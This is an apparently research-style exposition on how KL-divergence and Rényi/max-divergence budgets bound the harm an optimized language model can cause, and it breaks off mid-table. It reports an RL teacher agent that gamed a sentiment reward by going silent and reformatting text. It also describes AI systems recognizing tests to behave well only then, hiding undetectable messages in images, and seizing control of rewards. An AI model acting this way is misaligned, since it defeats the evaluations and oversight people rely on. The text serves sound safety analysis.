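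Recent training runs fall on both sides of these figures. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, trained a Mistral model and four Qwen2.5 models for safety, then fine-tuned them on GSM8K mathematics problems with many settings. Most runs ended within 0.3 nats per token of the starting model. Safety and helpfulness scores both fell as the divergence grew, and helpfulness almost collapsed near 0.3 nats per token. Over a 100-token answer, 0.3 nats per token adds up to 30 nats, which is enough to raise any event with a base probability above about 10⁻¹³ to certainty.

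Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) report a run with much lower KL divergence in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*. They trained VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, to refuse harmful requests. The run used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several responses to the same prompt, with a KL penalty toward the starting model. The logged divergence stayed below about 0.0019 nats per token, and responses averaged roughly 750 to 790 tokens, so the total was at most about 1.5 nats per response. Even this budget allows a harmful event with a one-in-a-million probability under the starting model to reach a probability of 0.138.

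Such totals are rough. In the GRPO run, the model sampled only from its more probable tokens and at a reduced temperature, but the log used its full distribution, so Latif and colleagues warn that the logged figure is not an unbiased estimate of the KL divergence. Multiplying by the average length can also mislead. Suppose half of responses have 100 tokens at 0.01 nats each, and the other half 1,000 tokens at 0.05 nats each. The true average is 25.5 nats per response. Averaging within each response first gives 0.03 nats per token, and multiplying that by the average length of 550 tokens gives 16.5 nats. It is safer to add up the divergence over each response and then average the sums.

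### The worst case, one token at a time

The worst-case distribution makes every harmful response more likely by one factor and every safe response less likely by another. A model that generates text token by token can produce this distribution without choosing whole responses in advance, if it can compute the probability of harm given the text so far.

Let h(s) be the probability that a response beginning with the text s turns out harmful if the base model finishes it. Adding up the worst-case probabilities of all responses that begin with s gives P(s) times

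g(s) = (q*/p)·h(s) + ((1 − q*)/(1 − p))·(1 − h(s)).

So g(s) is the density ratio of the text so far. It starts at 1 before the first token, where h = p. If sv is the text s followed by the token v, the worst-case probability of v is

Q(v | s) = P(v | s) · g(sv)/g(s).

A token becomes more likely if it raises h, the probability of eventual harm under the base model, and less likely if it lowers h. Tokens that leave h unchanged keep their base probability and add nothing to the KL divergence.

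For example, suppose a model opens its response to a dangerous request with "Sure" once in a thousand times. After that opening, it gives harmful instructions once in a thousand times, and after any other opening it never does. The base harm rate is one in a million, and with a budget of 1 nat, q* is 0.095. The worst case divides the budget like this:

| Step | Base probability | Worst-case probability | Divergence at this step | How often the worst case gets there |
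|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening with "Sure" | 0.001 | 0.096 | 0.35 | always |
| Harmful instructions after "Sure" | 0.001 | 0.991 | 6.79 | 9.6% |

The expected total is 0.35 + 0.096 × 6.79, or 1.00 nats. But a response that opens with "Sure" uses over 7 nats, and every other response uses 0.35. A KL budget on whole responses limits only the average, so a model can stay close to the base model in most responses and diverge sharply in a few.

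Nobody knows h exactly, so a model would have to learn during training which early tokens make the harmful event more likely. This is another reason real models may stay well below the worst case.

### Enforcing a budget during generation

The chain rule also makes a budget enforceable while a model is generating. Anchored Decoding, which He and colleagues developed to prevent verbatim copying, does this at every token. Let P be the safe model and R the more capable but risky one. At each step the method looks for the next-token distribution closest to R, in KL divergence, among those within an allowance kₜ of P. The solution is a weighted geometric mean:

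Q(v) is proportional to P(v)^w · R(v)^(1−w).

If R is within the allowance, w is 0 and the method samples from R unchanged. Otherwise, a numerical search finds the w between 0 and 1 at which the divergence from P equals kₜ. Suppose the next word of a memorized passage has probability 0.05 under P and 0.99 under R, and the two models agree on the relative probabilities of all other words. With an allowance of 1 nat, w is 0.58 and the memorized word has probability 0.56.

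A constant allowance would go partly unused wherever the two models agree, so the method lets unspent budget accumulate. With a basic rate of k nats per token, the allowance at token t is t·k minus everything spent so far. If the first five tokens use none of it, the sixth may use up to 6k. The method also subtracts an amount that depends on the prompt, which is the average log density ratio of the five prompt tokens that R favors most strongly over P. A prompt containing the opening of a famous novel therefore starts the response with a negative budget, and the method samples from the safe model until enough allowance has accumulated to offset it. He and colleagues chose this deduction because they found that copying tends to begin early in a response. Removing either the accumulation or the deduction gave a worse trade-off between copying and quality.

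They tested the method on passages from 16 copyrighted novels and measured copying with six scores of textual overlap. The main pair of models was Llama 3.1 70B and TinyComma 1.8B, a small model they trained on openly licensed text. Among settings that removed at least 75% of the difference in copying between the two models, the best reached a factual accuracy of 0.53 on generated biographies and a fluency score of 4.02 out of 5. TinyComma alone scored 0.09 and 3.0, and the best rival method scored 0.44 and 3.77. Generation was about 1.1 times slower than with the large model alone. Five other pairs of models, which they combined byte by byte because their vocabularies differ, gave similar results.

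The guarantee behind these results is much weaker. He and colleagues tried rates from 0.1 to 20 nats per token with a limit of 200 tokens, so K ranged from 20 to 4,000 nats. Even the smallest of these budgets is above the 13.8 nats that make a one-in-a-million harm certain. For copying, the base probabilities are far lower. Take again the passage of 100 tokens to which the safe model gives a probability of about 10⁻¹³⁰:

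| Nats per token | K for 200 tokens | Permitted probability of copying |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 0.068 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 200 | 0.67 |
| 1.5 or more | 300 or more | 1 |

Eight of the eleven rates they tried are in the last row. The measured reduction in copying must therefore come from how the two models differ, and the paper's analysis supports this. The risky model's per-token divergence from the safe model was very large more often when it continued passages from copyrighted books than when it wrote biographies or new stories, so the allowance restricts the output mostly where copying is likely. They note that an obscure fact only the larger model has learned can cause equally large divergences, so the method may also suppress some of these facts.

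However, the method guarantees more than a KL budget of K does. Its proof shows that the allowances add up to K in every response, whereas a KL budget limits only the average over responses. The worst-case distribution for K = 20 would copy the passage in 6.8% of responses and use more than 290 nats in each of them. Anchored Decoding can't do this because it limits every response to 20 nats. If each of the 100 tokens has a base probability of 1/20, its best chance of copying the passage comes from using 0.2 nats on each token, which raises each token's probability to 0.24. The probability of copying all 100 tokens is then about 10⁻⁶³.

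This gain depends on how the improbability is spread. If a single token were the only obstacle and the rest of the passage followed automatically, the method could save its budget for that token, and the limit for K = 20 would be close to 6.8% again. The "Sure" example is in between, with two obstacles of one in a thousand each. A cap of 1 nat on every response lowers the permitted harm there from 0.095 to 0.016. Harms that need many separate unlikely steps therefore benefit greatly from a cap on every response, and harms that follow from one unlikely decision benefit hardly at all. (A variant of the method limits the largest density ratio at each token instead, which gives a stronger guarantee.)

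### Ten or twenty nats for a conversation

Cohen and colleagues tested how a reinforcement learning agent uses a fixed budget for a whole episode. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral, an open-weight language model, played the student. After each student reply, a small classifier rated how positive the reply sounded from 0 to 1, and the agent received this rating as its reward. The conversation ended at 256 tokens.

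The base distribution for the teacher was also Mixtral, and the agent's design kept its divergence from Mixtral within 10 or 20 nats per episode. Only the teacher's tokens count toward this total, because the student's tokens come from the same model whether or not the teacher has changed and so add no divergence under the chain rule.

The trained agents, playing the teacher, earned reward by saying nothing, which was simpler than being encouraging. A silent teacher tended to get a silent student, and the classifier rated an empty reply as neutral, worth 0.5. Empty exchanges are also short, so more of them fit into 256 tokens. With 20 nats, the agent used much of its budget in the first few turns to establish this pattern. Continuing it then added little KL, because Mixtral also assigns high probability to a silent conversation staying silent. The agent later used more of its budget to switch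 from double to single line spacing, which made room for more replies. With 10 nats, the agent had too little budget to change the spacing or reliably force empty replies, but it still used almost all of it trying and had moderate success.

GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of conversations. The table gives the share of comparisons that the more heavily optimized teacher won:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
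|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against base model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10 nats against base model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

The exact bound easily allows this behavior, since a budget of 20 nats is enough to make any event with a base probability above about 2 × 10⁻⁹ certain. Spread over 256 tokens, the budget is less than 0.08 nats per token, roughly a quarter of the 0.3 nats per token that Sabbaghi and colleagues measured in ordinary fine-tuning.

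Cohen and colleagues found that longer conversations with the same total budget did not stay closer to the base model, even though the divergence per token was lower. In longer episodes, the share of empty replies was about the same with 10 nats and higher with 20. The divergence needed to switch to empty replies does not depend on how long the agent keeps giving them, so a longer conversation just has more turns after the switch. They recommend that developers consider total rather than per-token divergence. The experiment involved only one reward and one base model, and they discarded one of the four 10-nat runs because the agent had learned too little. It does show that ordinary reinforcement learning can find an early, low-divergence switch of the kind on which the worst case depends.

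### What an average over prompts guarantees

So far the budget has applied to the responses to one prompt. Training usually controls an average over many prompts. For a prompt x, let pₓ and qₓ be the harm probabilities under the base model and the trained model, and let Pₓ and Qₓ be their distributions over responses. Then

d( average qₓ ‖ average pₓ ) ≤ average of d(qₓ‖pₓ) ≤ average of D(Qₓ‖Pₓ) ≤ K.

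The first inequality holds because the binary KL is jointly convex, so the divergence between averaged probabilities is at most the average of the individual divergences. The overall result also follows from the chain rule if we treat the prompt as the first part of the text. Both models receive the same mix of prompts, so the prompt adds no divergence, and the divergence between the two distributions over prompts and responses is the average of D(Qₓ‖Pₓ). Harm is an event defined on the prompt and response together, so the exact bound applies to it.

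The average harm rate is therefore at most q*, calculated from the average base rate and the average budget. This bound can be loose when the base rates differ. Suppose 1% of prompts have a base rate of 10⁻⁴ and the rest can't cause harm at all. The average base rate is 10⁻⁶, and for an average budget of 1 nat the bound is 0.095. But harm can occur on only 1% of prompts, so the true maximum is 0.01.

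A limit on the average divergence gives a much weaker guarantee for a particular kind of prompt. If one kind makes up 1% of the mix and the model matches the base model on the rest, the divergence on that kind can be 100 times the average. With an average budget of 0.1 nats and a base rate of one in a million on every prompt, the average harm rate is at most 0.012. But a model could use the whole budget on the 1%, where a divergence of 10 nats allows a harm probability of 0.763. The average harm rate would then be only 0.0076, so a test on the usual mix of prompts would find a harmful response about once in 130 attempts.

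This concentration is a normal result of fine-tuning on a narrow task. Sabbaghi and colleagues study how to train a model so that later fine-tuning does not undo its safety training. They assume that the later fine-tuning stays within a KL budget averaged over prompts, so that the model may change a great deal on the prompts relevant to the new task. He and colleagues guarantee their K for every prompt. A developer who expects users to search for the worst prompt needs a guarantee for every prompt, because those users' prompts won't match the mix used for the average.

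Even an average divergence applies to deployment only if the measured prompts resemble those in use. If no kind of prompt is more than five times as common in deployment as in the measurement, the average divergence in deployment is at most five times the measured one. The measurement doesn't limit the divergence on prompts it left out.

A KL budget measured on prompts in one format does not cover prompts in another. In the GRPO run by Latif and colleagues, every training prompt included an instruction to consider whether the request was safe and to refuse harmful ones, so that the model would produce enough safe responses to learn from. They removed the instruction for the final test because people who download an open model may not use one. They point out that the KL divergence with the instruction present does not bound the change in harm without it. The 0.138 calculated above for a 1.5-nat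 response therefore applies only to the training format, and only as an average over the training prompts.

Their results give some idea of how behavior can differ outside the measured prompts. The GRPO run had the highest training reward of their three methods, but the share of unsafe responses in plain chat barely changed, from 15.4% to 15.2%. The model solved 176 of 200 mathematics problems, down from 186, mostly because it more often failed to give a final answer. With a p-value of 0.052, this drop could be due to chance. If it is real, a per-token divergence that looked negligible in training accompanied a visible change on prompts outside the KL measurement.

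### Repeated use

The same reasoning covers a system that runs many times. We can treat a million episodes as one very long text, where an episode is one complete run, such as a conversation or a task. The harm event is then "at least one episode causes harm". If episodes are independent under the base model and each has a 10⁻¹² probability of causing harm, this event has a base probability of about 10⁻⁶.

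With 1 nat for all million episodes together, the probability of at least one harm can reach about 9.5%. The system can get close to this without coordinating its episodes. If it uses a millionth of a nat on each, it can raise the harm rate per episode to about 9.5 × 10⁻⁸, which gives a 9.1% chance of at least one harm. Using the whole nat on a single episode would give only 4.3%. A total of 13.8 nats is enough to make at least one harm certain.

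A separate budget of 1 nat for each episode allows far more harm, because the total divergence over a million episodes can reach a million nats. Each episode can cause harm with probability 0.043. At that rate, a million episodes would include about 43,000 harmful ones on average, and the chance of avoiding harm altogether would be practically zero.

Budgets for single responses or conversations, like those in the experiments above, reset each time. They can limit the rate of harm, which may be enough when each harm is small and the developer can correct the system after the first few. If a single harm would be intolerable, the budget has to cover the system's whole period of use, as it does in the theorems on imitation by Cohen and colleagues. This is hard for a language model with fixed weights, because if its average divergence per response is D, its total after n independent responses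 is nD, which eventually passes any fixed limit. Keeping a million responses within 1 nat requires an average of a millionth of a nat per response, over a thousand times less than the 0.0019 nats that the gentle GRPO run allowed for a single token.

A user who resubmits a request many times also multiplies the budget. Suppose a model may diverge from its base by at most 0.001 nats per response, and the base harm rate is one in a million. A single response is then harmful with probability at most 0.00023. Over 1,000 attempts, the total budget is 1 nat and the base model's probability of at least one harmful response is about 0.001, so the model's probability of at least one is at most 0.221. Independent attempts, each at the single-response limit, reach 0.20.

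Repeated training can weaken a guarantee even faster. Suppose a developer updates a model several times, and each version must stay within 1 nat of the version before it. The first update can raise the probability of harm from one in a million to 0.095, the second can raise it to 0.68, and the third can make harm certain. If the developer instead measured every version against the original model and allowed 3 nats in total, the probability could reach only 0.26. Divergences between successive versions don't simply add up to the divergence from the original, so the reference model has to stay fixed if the bound is to rely on the original harm rate.

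## When the base distribution is only approximately safe

Every bound so far assumes the base harm rate p is known. In practice, a developer must estimate p by testing the base model, or argue that p is small because the model imitates people who don't cause the harm. Testing gives a usable upper limit on p, but never a very small one. The imitation argument gives a much weaker limit than one might expect, because training controls the KL divergence in the opposite direction from the one these bounds use.

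### What testing can establish

Suppose a developer draws N independent responses from the base model and finds no harm in any of them. With a harm rate of p, this happens with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this probability equals 0.05. Taking logarithms gives p ≈ ln(20)/N, or about 3/N. If we put this limit into the exact bound, we get the following:

| Harmless samples | 95% upper limit on p | q* for K = 1 | q* for K = 10 |
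|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.003 | 0.272 | 1 |
| 1 million | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.105 | 0.823 |
| 1 billion | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.063 | 0.545 |

Errors in p have little effect on q*, because q* depends on p roughly through its logarithm. A developer who wants a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong about p, instead of one in twenty, has to raise the upper limit on p from 3 to 13.8 per million. For K = 1, this raises q* only from 0.105 to 0.123. Even if the million samples had contained ten harmful responses, the 95% limit would be 17 per million and q* would be 0.125.

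For the same reason, more testing helps little. Using a thousand times as many samples lowers q* from 0.105 to 0.063, and no feasible number of samples would lower it to 0.01.

A precise estimate of p matters more when the budget is very small. With K = 10⁻⁶, raising p from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ increases q* more than fivefold, from 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁵.

This assumes that the test prompts and sampling settings match those in deployment. If some kinds of prompt are up to 100 times more common in deployment, p could be up to 100 times the limit from testing. With a million test samples, this raises q* from 0.105 to 0.182. As with a measured divergence, testing gives no limit for kinds of prompt that it left out.

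Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* gives several reasons to expect such a mismatch. Conditions in deployment may differ from those in the test, and attackers may try things that the testers did not think of. An AI system may also recognize a test and behave well only while it lasts. In that case, the test prompts contain a cue that deployment prompts lack, so more samples of the same kind won't help.

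The tester must also be able to recognize harm. If a judge catches only half of all harmful responses, the limit doubles to about 6/N, which again changes q* little. But Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, cite proofs that a model can hide a secret message in an image so that no feasible inspection can detect it. For such a harm, even a million samples that look harmless put no limit on p.

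### Harm bounds for individual situations

Instead of testing in advance, one can bound the probability of harm for each action when the system proposes it. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) derives such bounds for a learner that weights many theories of the world by their prior plausibility and their fit to the data. The learner ranks the theories by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it. If α is small enough, the true theory very probably stays in this set at all times. The highest probability of harm predicted by any theory in the set is then an upper limit on the true probability. Averaging these limits over the base model's responses to a prompt would give a value of p for that prompt, even if no test had included it.

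The guarantee assumes that the true theory is among those the learner considers and has a positive prior weight. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an unsigned forum draft, objects that checking this for an open-world system would require showing that its world model is adequate, which is much of the original safety problem. The learner also needs a well-chosen α. Bengio and colleagues tested the method in a small simulated game with ten possible actions, where too high a reward caused an explosion. The guardrail rejected almost every action when α was near 0, and explosions were frequent when α was near 1. An overcautious estimate would do less damage as an input to a KL bound, since overestimating p tenfold raises q* only a little at budgets around 1 nat.

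### Imitation controls the opposite direction

Developers may also trust a base model because they trained it to imitate a trusted policy T, such as a group of careful human writers. In this kind of training, the model P learns to give high probability to examples from T. The average loss is

average under T of ln(1/P(y)) = D(T‖P) + entropy of T.

The entropy does not depend on P, so lowering the loss lowers D(T‖P). To limit how often P does things T would not do, we would want to control D(P‖T) instead. Calculating that requires the probability that T gives to P's outputs. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning (2025)* notes this problem for agents that learn from an expert's demonstrations, which show what the expert did but not the expert's probabilities for other actions.

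If T is a model, its probabilities may be available. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (Liu, Wei and Zimmert, 2026) studies how a student model P can learn from a teacher T while keeping D(P‖T) small. The learned student's divergence is within a constant factor of the best candidate's, plus an error inversely proportional to the number of training episodes. But the result requires every candidate student to have a finite divergence from the teacher, so no candidate can do anything the teacher never does. It therefore assumes, rather than shows, that the student cannot cause a harm that is impossible under T.

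How large can p be if only D(T‖P) is small? Suppose T never causes the harm and D(T‖P) ≤ ε. The data-processing inequality holds in this direction too, so

d(0‖p) = ln( 1/(1 − p) ) ≤ ε, which gives p ≤ 1 − e^(−ε).

An imitator P reaches this limit if it follows T with probability e^(−ε) and otherwise produces something harmful that T never produces. Each output of T is then e^(−ε) times as likely under P as under T, so D(T‖P) is exactly ε. D(P‖T) is infinite because T gives the harmful outputs zero probability.

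We can now bound the harm after optimization in two steps, first from ε to p and then from p and K to q*:

| ε = D(T‖P), in nats | Largest p | q* for K = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.678 |
| 0.01 | 0.00995 | 0.357 |
| 0.001 | 0.0010 | 0.221 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 0.095 |

With ε = 0.01, an observer who sees a response from T gains on average only 0.01 nats of evidence that it came from T and not P. Even with P this close to T, a budget of 1 nat allows harm in 36% of responses, although T never causes any.

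Here ε is the divergence over the whole response, not per token. A per-token divergence of 0.001 nats, averaged over texts from T, adds up to 0.5 nats over 500 tokens, which allows p to be as large as 0.39. A total of 1 nat is enough to make harm certain. For an agent that acts without resets, ε is the divergence over its whole period of operation.

A developer would also struggle to verify that ε is small, because the measured loss includes the entropy of T, and nobody knows the entropy of human writing to within a hundredth of a nat per response. If the developer can test the base model on prompts that match deployment, the 3/N limit will usually be much tighter than any limit from imitation.

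Cohen and colleagues express the problem as a missing triangle inequality. For ordinary distances, two points close to a third must be close to each other. Their Proposition 1 shows that this fails for KL divergence, since D(Q‖P) and D(T‖P) can both be as small as we like while D(Q‖T) is infinite. In their example, P and Q are identical and take a certain action with probability ε/2, while T never takes it. D(Q‖P) is then zero and D(T‖P) is about ε/2. Harm can still be rare when the divergence is infinite. With ε = 0.01, Q takes the forbidden action only once in 200 times. The two-step bound shows how far an optimizer can raise that probability.

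### Why a careful imitator leaves room for an optimizer

In the two-step bound, the worst imitator puts all of its spare probability on harm. A real imitator's mistakes might mostly be odd phrasing and wrong facts, which would make p much smaller than 1 − e^(−ε). However, Theorem 1 of Cohen and colleagues is a reason to worry about even an ideal learner in new situations.

The imitator is a Bayesian learner that considers every computable way of predicting a sequence. Each prediction rule is a program, and its prior weight halves with every extra bit of length. This is Solomonoff induction, an idealized form of learning that no computer can carry out exactly. The learner observes a series of actions by trusted people and predicts what they would do next. Those predictions are the base distribution P. An agent chooses actions to maximize a utility function, such as total reward, while keeping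 its KL divergence from P within a budget.

Now suppose that something happens for the first time, an event E that a short program can recognize. One of their examples is being about to send an email to the White House. The theorem concerns the agent's behavior from that moment on. For any target below the highest achievable expected utility, some policy beats the target while its divergence from P stays below Δ ln 2 nats. The number Δ is a program length in bits, and it has four parts:

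- a constant for the code that searches for a good policy and switches to it;
- the length of the shortest program for the utility function;
- the length of the shortest program that recognizes E;
- the length of the shortest program for the target multiplied by the probability that the learner gave to the history so far, which tells the search when to stop.

(The printed theorem has Δ/ln 2, about twice as much, but the proof gives the smaller figure.)

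To prove this, we take any program that predicts the trusted people and modify it so that, after E happens, it predicts actions that maximize the utility. The modification adds at most Δ bits, so the new program has at least 2^(−Δ) times the prior weight of the original. Both programs make identical predictions until E happens, so no amount of data from before then can change the ratio of their weights.

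The same holds for every program the learner considers, so when E happens, at least a fraction 2^(−Δ) of the total weight belongs to programs that predict a switch to maximizing utility. P therefore gives every sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the utility-maximizing policy gives it. The density ratio of that policy to P never exceeds 2^Δ, and the divergence is at most Δ ln 2, however long the agent follows the new policy.

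If the utility-maximizing policy always causes harm, the imitator's harm rate after E is at least 2^(−Δ), even if the trusted people would never cause harm. A budget of Δ ln 2 nats is then enough to make harm certain. The agent can copy P until E happens, which adds no KL divergence, so its whole budget is still available when it departs from P.

More training data does not solve this, even if it makes new events rarer. Δ depends on the amount of data only because the simplest remaining new event may take longer to describe as the data grows. By Proposition 2, this description length grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The proof uses the event "the current step is number T", which is always new when it happens. Some very large step numbers, such as 10^100, have short descriptions, so there are always simple new events left.

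How worrying this is depends on the size of Δ, and Cohen and colleagues don't give a number for it. A budget of 20 nats is only about 29 bits, and the code for a policy search alone would take far more than that in an ordinary programming language. If the extra code took 100 bytes, or 800 bits, the limit would be about 555 nats, and the theorem would not show that a 20-nat budget is unsafe. But spread over a million tokens, 555 nats is less than 0.0006 nats per token, which is a tighter limit than developers commonly enforce in training. The theorem is therefore most relevant to agents that run for a long time on a budget that grows with every token.

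The theorem also makes strong assumptions about the learner. A neural network does not keep an explicit list of all programs, and its preference for simple behavior may differ from Solomonoff induction's. The theorem concerns high reward, so to draw a conclusion about harm, we must also assume that policies with nearly maximal reward are dangerous. Cohen and colleagues argue that this is plausible for a capable agent that could take control of its own reward.

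Their experiment with Mixtral, in which the agent playing a teacher learned to stay silent, supports only part of the argument. In it, an optimizer found a simple behavior to which an imitator gives too much probability. They doubt that even one in 22,000 training conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence, though they did not measure the frequency. From this they infer that the agent's divergence from the source of the training data exceeded 10 nats, although its divergence from Mixtral did not. The inference holds only if the agent kept silent in almost every conversation. If it did so in half of them, a frequency of one in 22,000 would imply a divergence of only about 4.3 nats.

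### A pessimistic imitator

Cohen and colleagues propose changing the imitator instead of the divergence. A Bayesian imitator averages the predictions of all its theories. A pessimistic one keeps only a plausible set, chosen with α as described above, and gives each action the lowest probability that any theory in the set gives it. Suppose three theories remain, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2:

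| Action | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Theory 3 | Bayesian average | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.3 |
| C | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.03 | 0 |

If Theory 1 is correct, the trusted person never takes action C. The Bayesian average still gives C a probability of 0.03, so an optimizer with a KL budget of about 3.5 nats could make C certain. The pessimistic imitator gives C a probability of zero, so no finite budget allows it. The imitator's action probabilities add up to 0.8, and with the remaining probability of 0.2 it asks the trusted person for help.

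Theorem 3, which comes from earlier work by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, gives a condition under which the correct theory stays in the plausible set. Let w be the correct theory's prior weight and δ an acceptable probability of failure. If α is below δw, the theory remains in the set at every step with probability at least 1 − δ. This holds because the reciprocal of the theory's posterior weight never rises in expectation as data arrive, so the probability that it ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ. Otherwise the posterior weight stays above δw, and therefore above α, which is enough to keep the theory in the set.

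As long as the correct theory is in the set, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the trusted policy T does. Theorem 4 follows because the divergence of Q from a base distribution is the average of ln(Q/base) under Q, so lowering the base probabilities cannot reduce it. Any Q within K nats of the pessimistic imitator is therefore also within K nats of T. For a policy that always picks an action, the exact bound then applies with T's harm rate in place of the imitator's. If T never causes the harm, Q cannot cause it either.

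This removes the problem of the two-step bound, but it has considerable drawbacks. A policy that never asks for help uses at least ln(1/0.8), or 0.22 nats, of its KL budget at each step like the one in the table, even if it does nothing unusual. After 100 such steps it has used 22 nats. The optimizer must therefore be free to stop and ask, and people must be available to answer. The earlier work proves that the cubes of the probabilities of asking for help have a finite sum over all time, so requests eventually become rare, but they may never stop. For example, a probability of 1/√t at step t satisfies the condition and leads to about 2,000 requests in the first million steps.

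The condition on α is also demanding. If the correct theory takes 100 bits to describe, its prior weight is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and a 1% chance of failure requires an α below 8 × 10⁻³³. With an α that small, the plausible set could include many strange theories, any one of which can block an action. A useful description of a person would probably take far more than 100 bits.

Nobody can compute the pessimistic imitator exactly, and Cohen and colleagues say finding a practical approximation is an open problem. They suggest a group of separately trained models might be a start, but they are reluctant to rely on such a group when a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the relevant theories.

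### Replies and related methods

In a forum discussion of Cohen and colleagues' paper, one commenter objects that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what people can't. Another commenter adds that we can often recognize a good result, such as a cure for malaria, even if the steps toward it look unlike anything a person would do. Cohen and colleagues accept that keeping an agent close to human behavior may limit its abilities, and they aim for only somewhat superhuman performance.

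Another commenter compares the Mixtral result to adversarial examples, where small changes to an image cause a classifier to make large errors. The commenter suggests penalizing unusual summaries of a text as well as unusual tokens. The data-processing inequality implies that a KL budget on the full text already limits how far the distribution of its summaries can diverge from that of the same base model. The extra penalty could therefore help only if it were tighter or used a base model that predicted summaries more accurately.

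Consensus sampling, by Kalai and colleagues, is related to the pessimistic imitator and already runs on real models. It takes k models, of which at least s should be safe, and the safe ones don't need to be identified. It draws an output from a randomly chosen model and computes the probability of that output under each model. It then accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these values divided by the average of all k. After R rejections, it gives no answer. The method rarely accepts an output that is likely under only one model.

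For every possible harm event, the sampler's harm rate is at most R times the average harm rate of the s safest models, so the sampler could serve as a base distribution. If the safest models had an average harm rate of one in a million and R were 4, p would be at most 4 × 10⁻⁶, and a further KL budget of 1 nat would give a q* of 0.108.

Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on 30 image prompts with three sources, one of which hid a credit card number in every image. Picking a source at random would give an unsafe image a third of the time. Consensus sampling produced no unsafe images, and the share of prompts without an answer fell from 37% at R = 1 to zero at R = 4. But with only 30 prompts, the 95% interval for the unsafe rate extends to 12%. The test was also easy, because the unsafe source assigned probability one to its own image and zero to all others.

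For long texts, even safe models may agree so little that the sampler almost never answers. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI (2025)* proposes a version of the sampler that tracks acceptance probabilities and excludes models it identifies as unsafe for a task. Neither version removes a flaw that all the models share. Kalai and colleagues give the example of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) that work on many models.

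## What limits on the density ratio guarantee instead

A KL budget limits the average logarithm of the density ratio, so it allows rare but very large ratios. With a budget of 1 nat, up to 16.7% of the outputs drawn from Q can have density ratios of 1,000 or more. For a one-in-a-million harm, every harmful output becomes 95,000 times more likely in the worst case at this budget.

Suppose that we cap the ratio itself, so that no output may become more than e^M times as likely as under P. M is then a limit on the max-divergence, the logarithm of the largest density ratio. Adding up Q(y) ≤ e^M·P(y) over all harmful outputs gives

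q ≤ p·e^M.

The upper bound on the probability of harm is now e^M times the base rate, so it falls in proportion to that rate. With M = 1, a one-in-a-million harm can reach a probability of 2.7 × 10⁻⁶, and a one-in-a-billion harm can reach 2.7 × 10⁻⁹. As long as the bound is below 1, it can be reached by multiplying the probability of every harmful outcome by e^M and scaling down the probabilities of the safe ones.

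The same sum works for graded harm. Weighting each output by its severity shows that the average severity under Q is at most e^M times the average under P. This holds even if severity has no maximum, whereas heavy-tailed severities can make the average unbounded under any KL budget. Caps also add up over repeated training. If each of three updates stays within a max-divergence of 1 nat from the version before, no output ends up more than e³, or about 20, times as likely as it was originally. By contrast, three updates of 1 nat each in KL divergence could make a one-in-a-million harm certain.

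Some KL-penalized training also implies a cap on the ratio. The optimal model multiplies each base probability by exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the penalty weight, and then rescales. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, no ratio exceeds e¹⁰, or about 22,026. A harmful event with a base probability of one in a million then has a probability of at most about 0.022, whereas the KL budget of 10 nats implied by the same β would allow up to 0.763. But the cap holds only for the exact optimum with a bounded reward, and a real training run may not reach that optimum.

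A developer can't verify a ratio cap from a trained model's samples alone. The samples give an estimate of the average log ratio, but the output with the largest ratio may not be among them. The cap usually has to come from how the system selects its outputs.

### Rényi divergence, between the average and the maximum

Rényi divergence is a family of measures with an adjustable order α. For α above 1,

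D_α(Q‖P) = ln( average under Q of (Q(y)/P(y))^(α−1) ) / (α − 1).

Powers give large ratios more weight than logarithms do, and a higher order α gives them still more. For a given P and Q, D_α never decreases as α grows. It approaches the KL divergence as α falls toward 1 and the max-divergence as α grows without limit. *Concentrated Differential Privacy* (2016) uses this family of divergences to study differential privacy, which limits how much the output of a computation can reveal about any one person's data.

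The harm bound follows from Hölder's inequality, which for non-negative numbers says that

Σ ab ≤ (Σ a^α)^(1/α) · (Σ b^(α/(α−1)))^((α−1)/α).

*Private and Federated Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2024) gives the short derivation. For each harmful output, let b be P(y)^((α−1)/α) and let a be Q(y)/b. The products ab then add up to q. The sum in the second factor is p. In the first factor, a^α is Q(y) times the density ratio to the power α − 1, and the sum over harmful outputs is at most the sum over all outputs, e^((α−1)D_α). Together these give

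q ≤ (p·e^(D_α))^((α−1)/α).

At order 2, the exponent is 1/2, so the bound is √(p·e^(D₂)). Reducing the harm probability p by a factor of 1,000 lowers this bound by a factor of about 32.

We can also calculate the exact maximum by sorting outputs into harmful and safe, since the data-processing inequality holds for every order. The maximum is the q above p that solves

q^α·p^(1−α) + (1 − q)^α·(1 − p)^(1−α) = e^((α−1)D_α).

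For a limit of 1 nat, the results are:

| Quantity limited to 1 nat | Exact maximum, p = 10⁻⁶ | Hölder bound, p = 10⁻⁶ | Exact maximum, p = 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|
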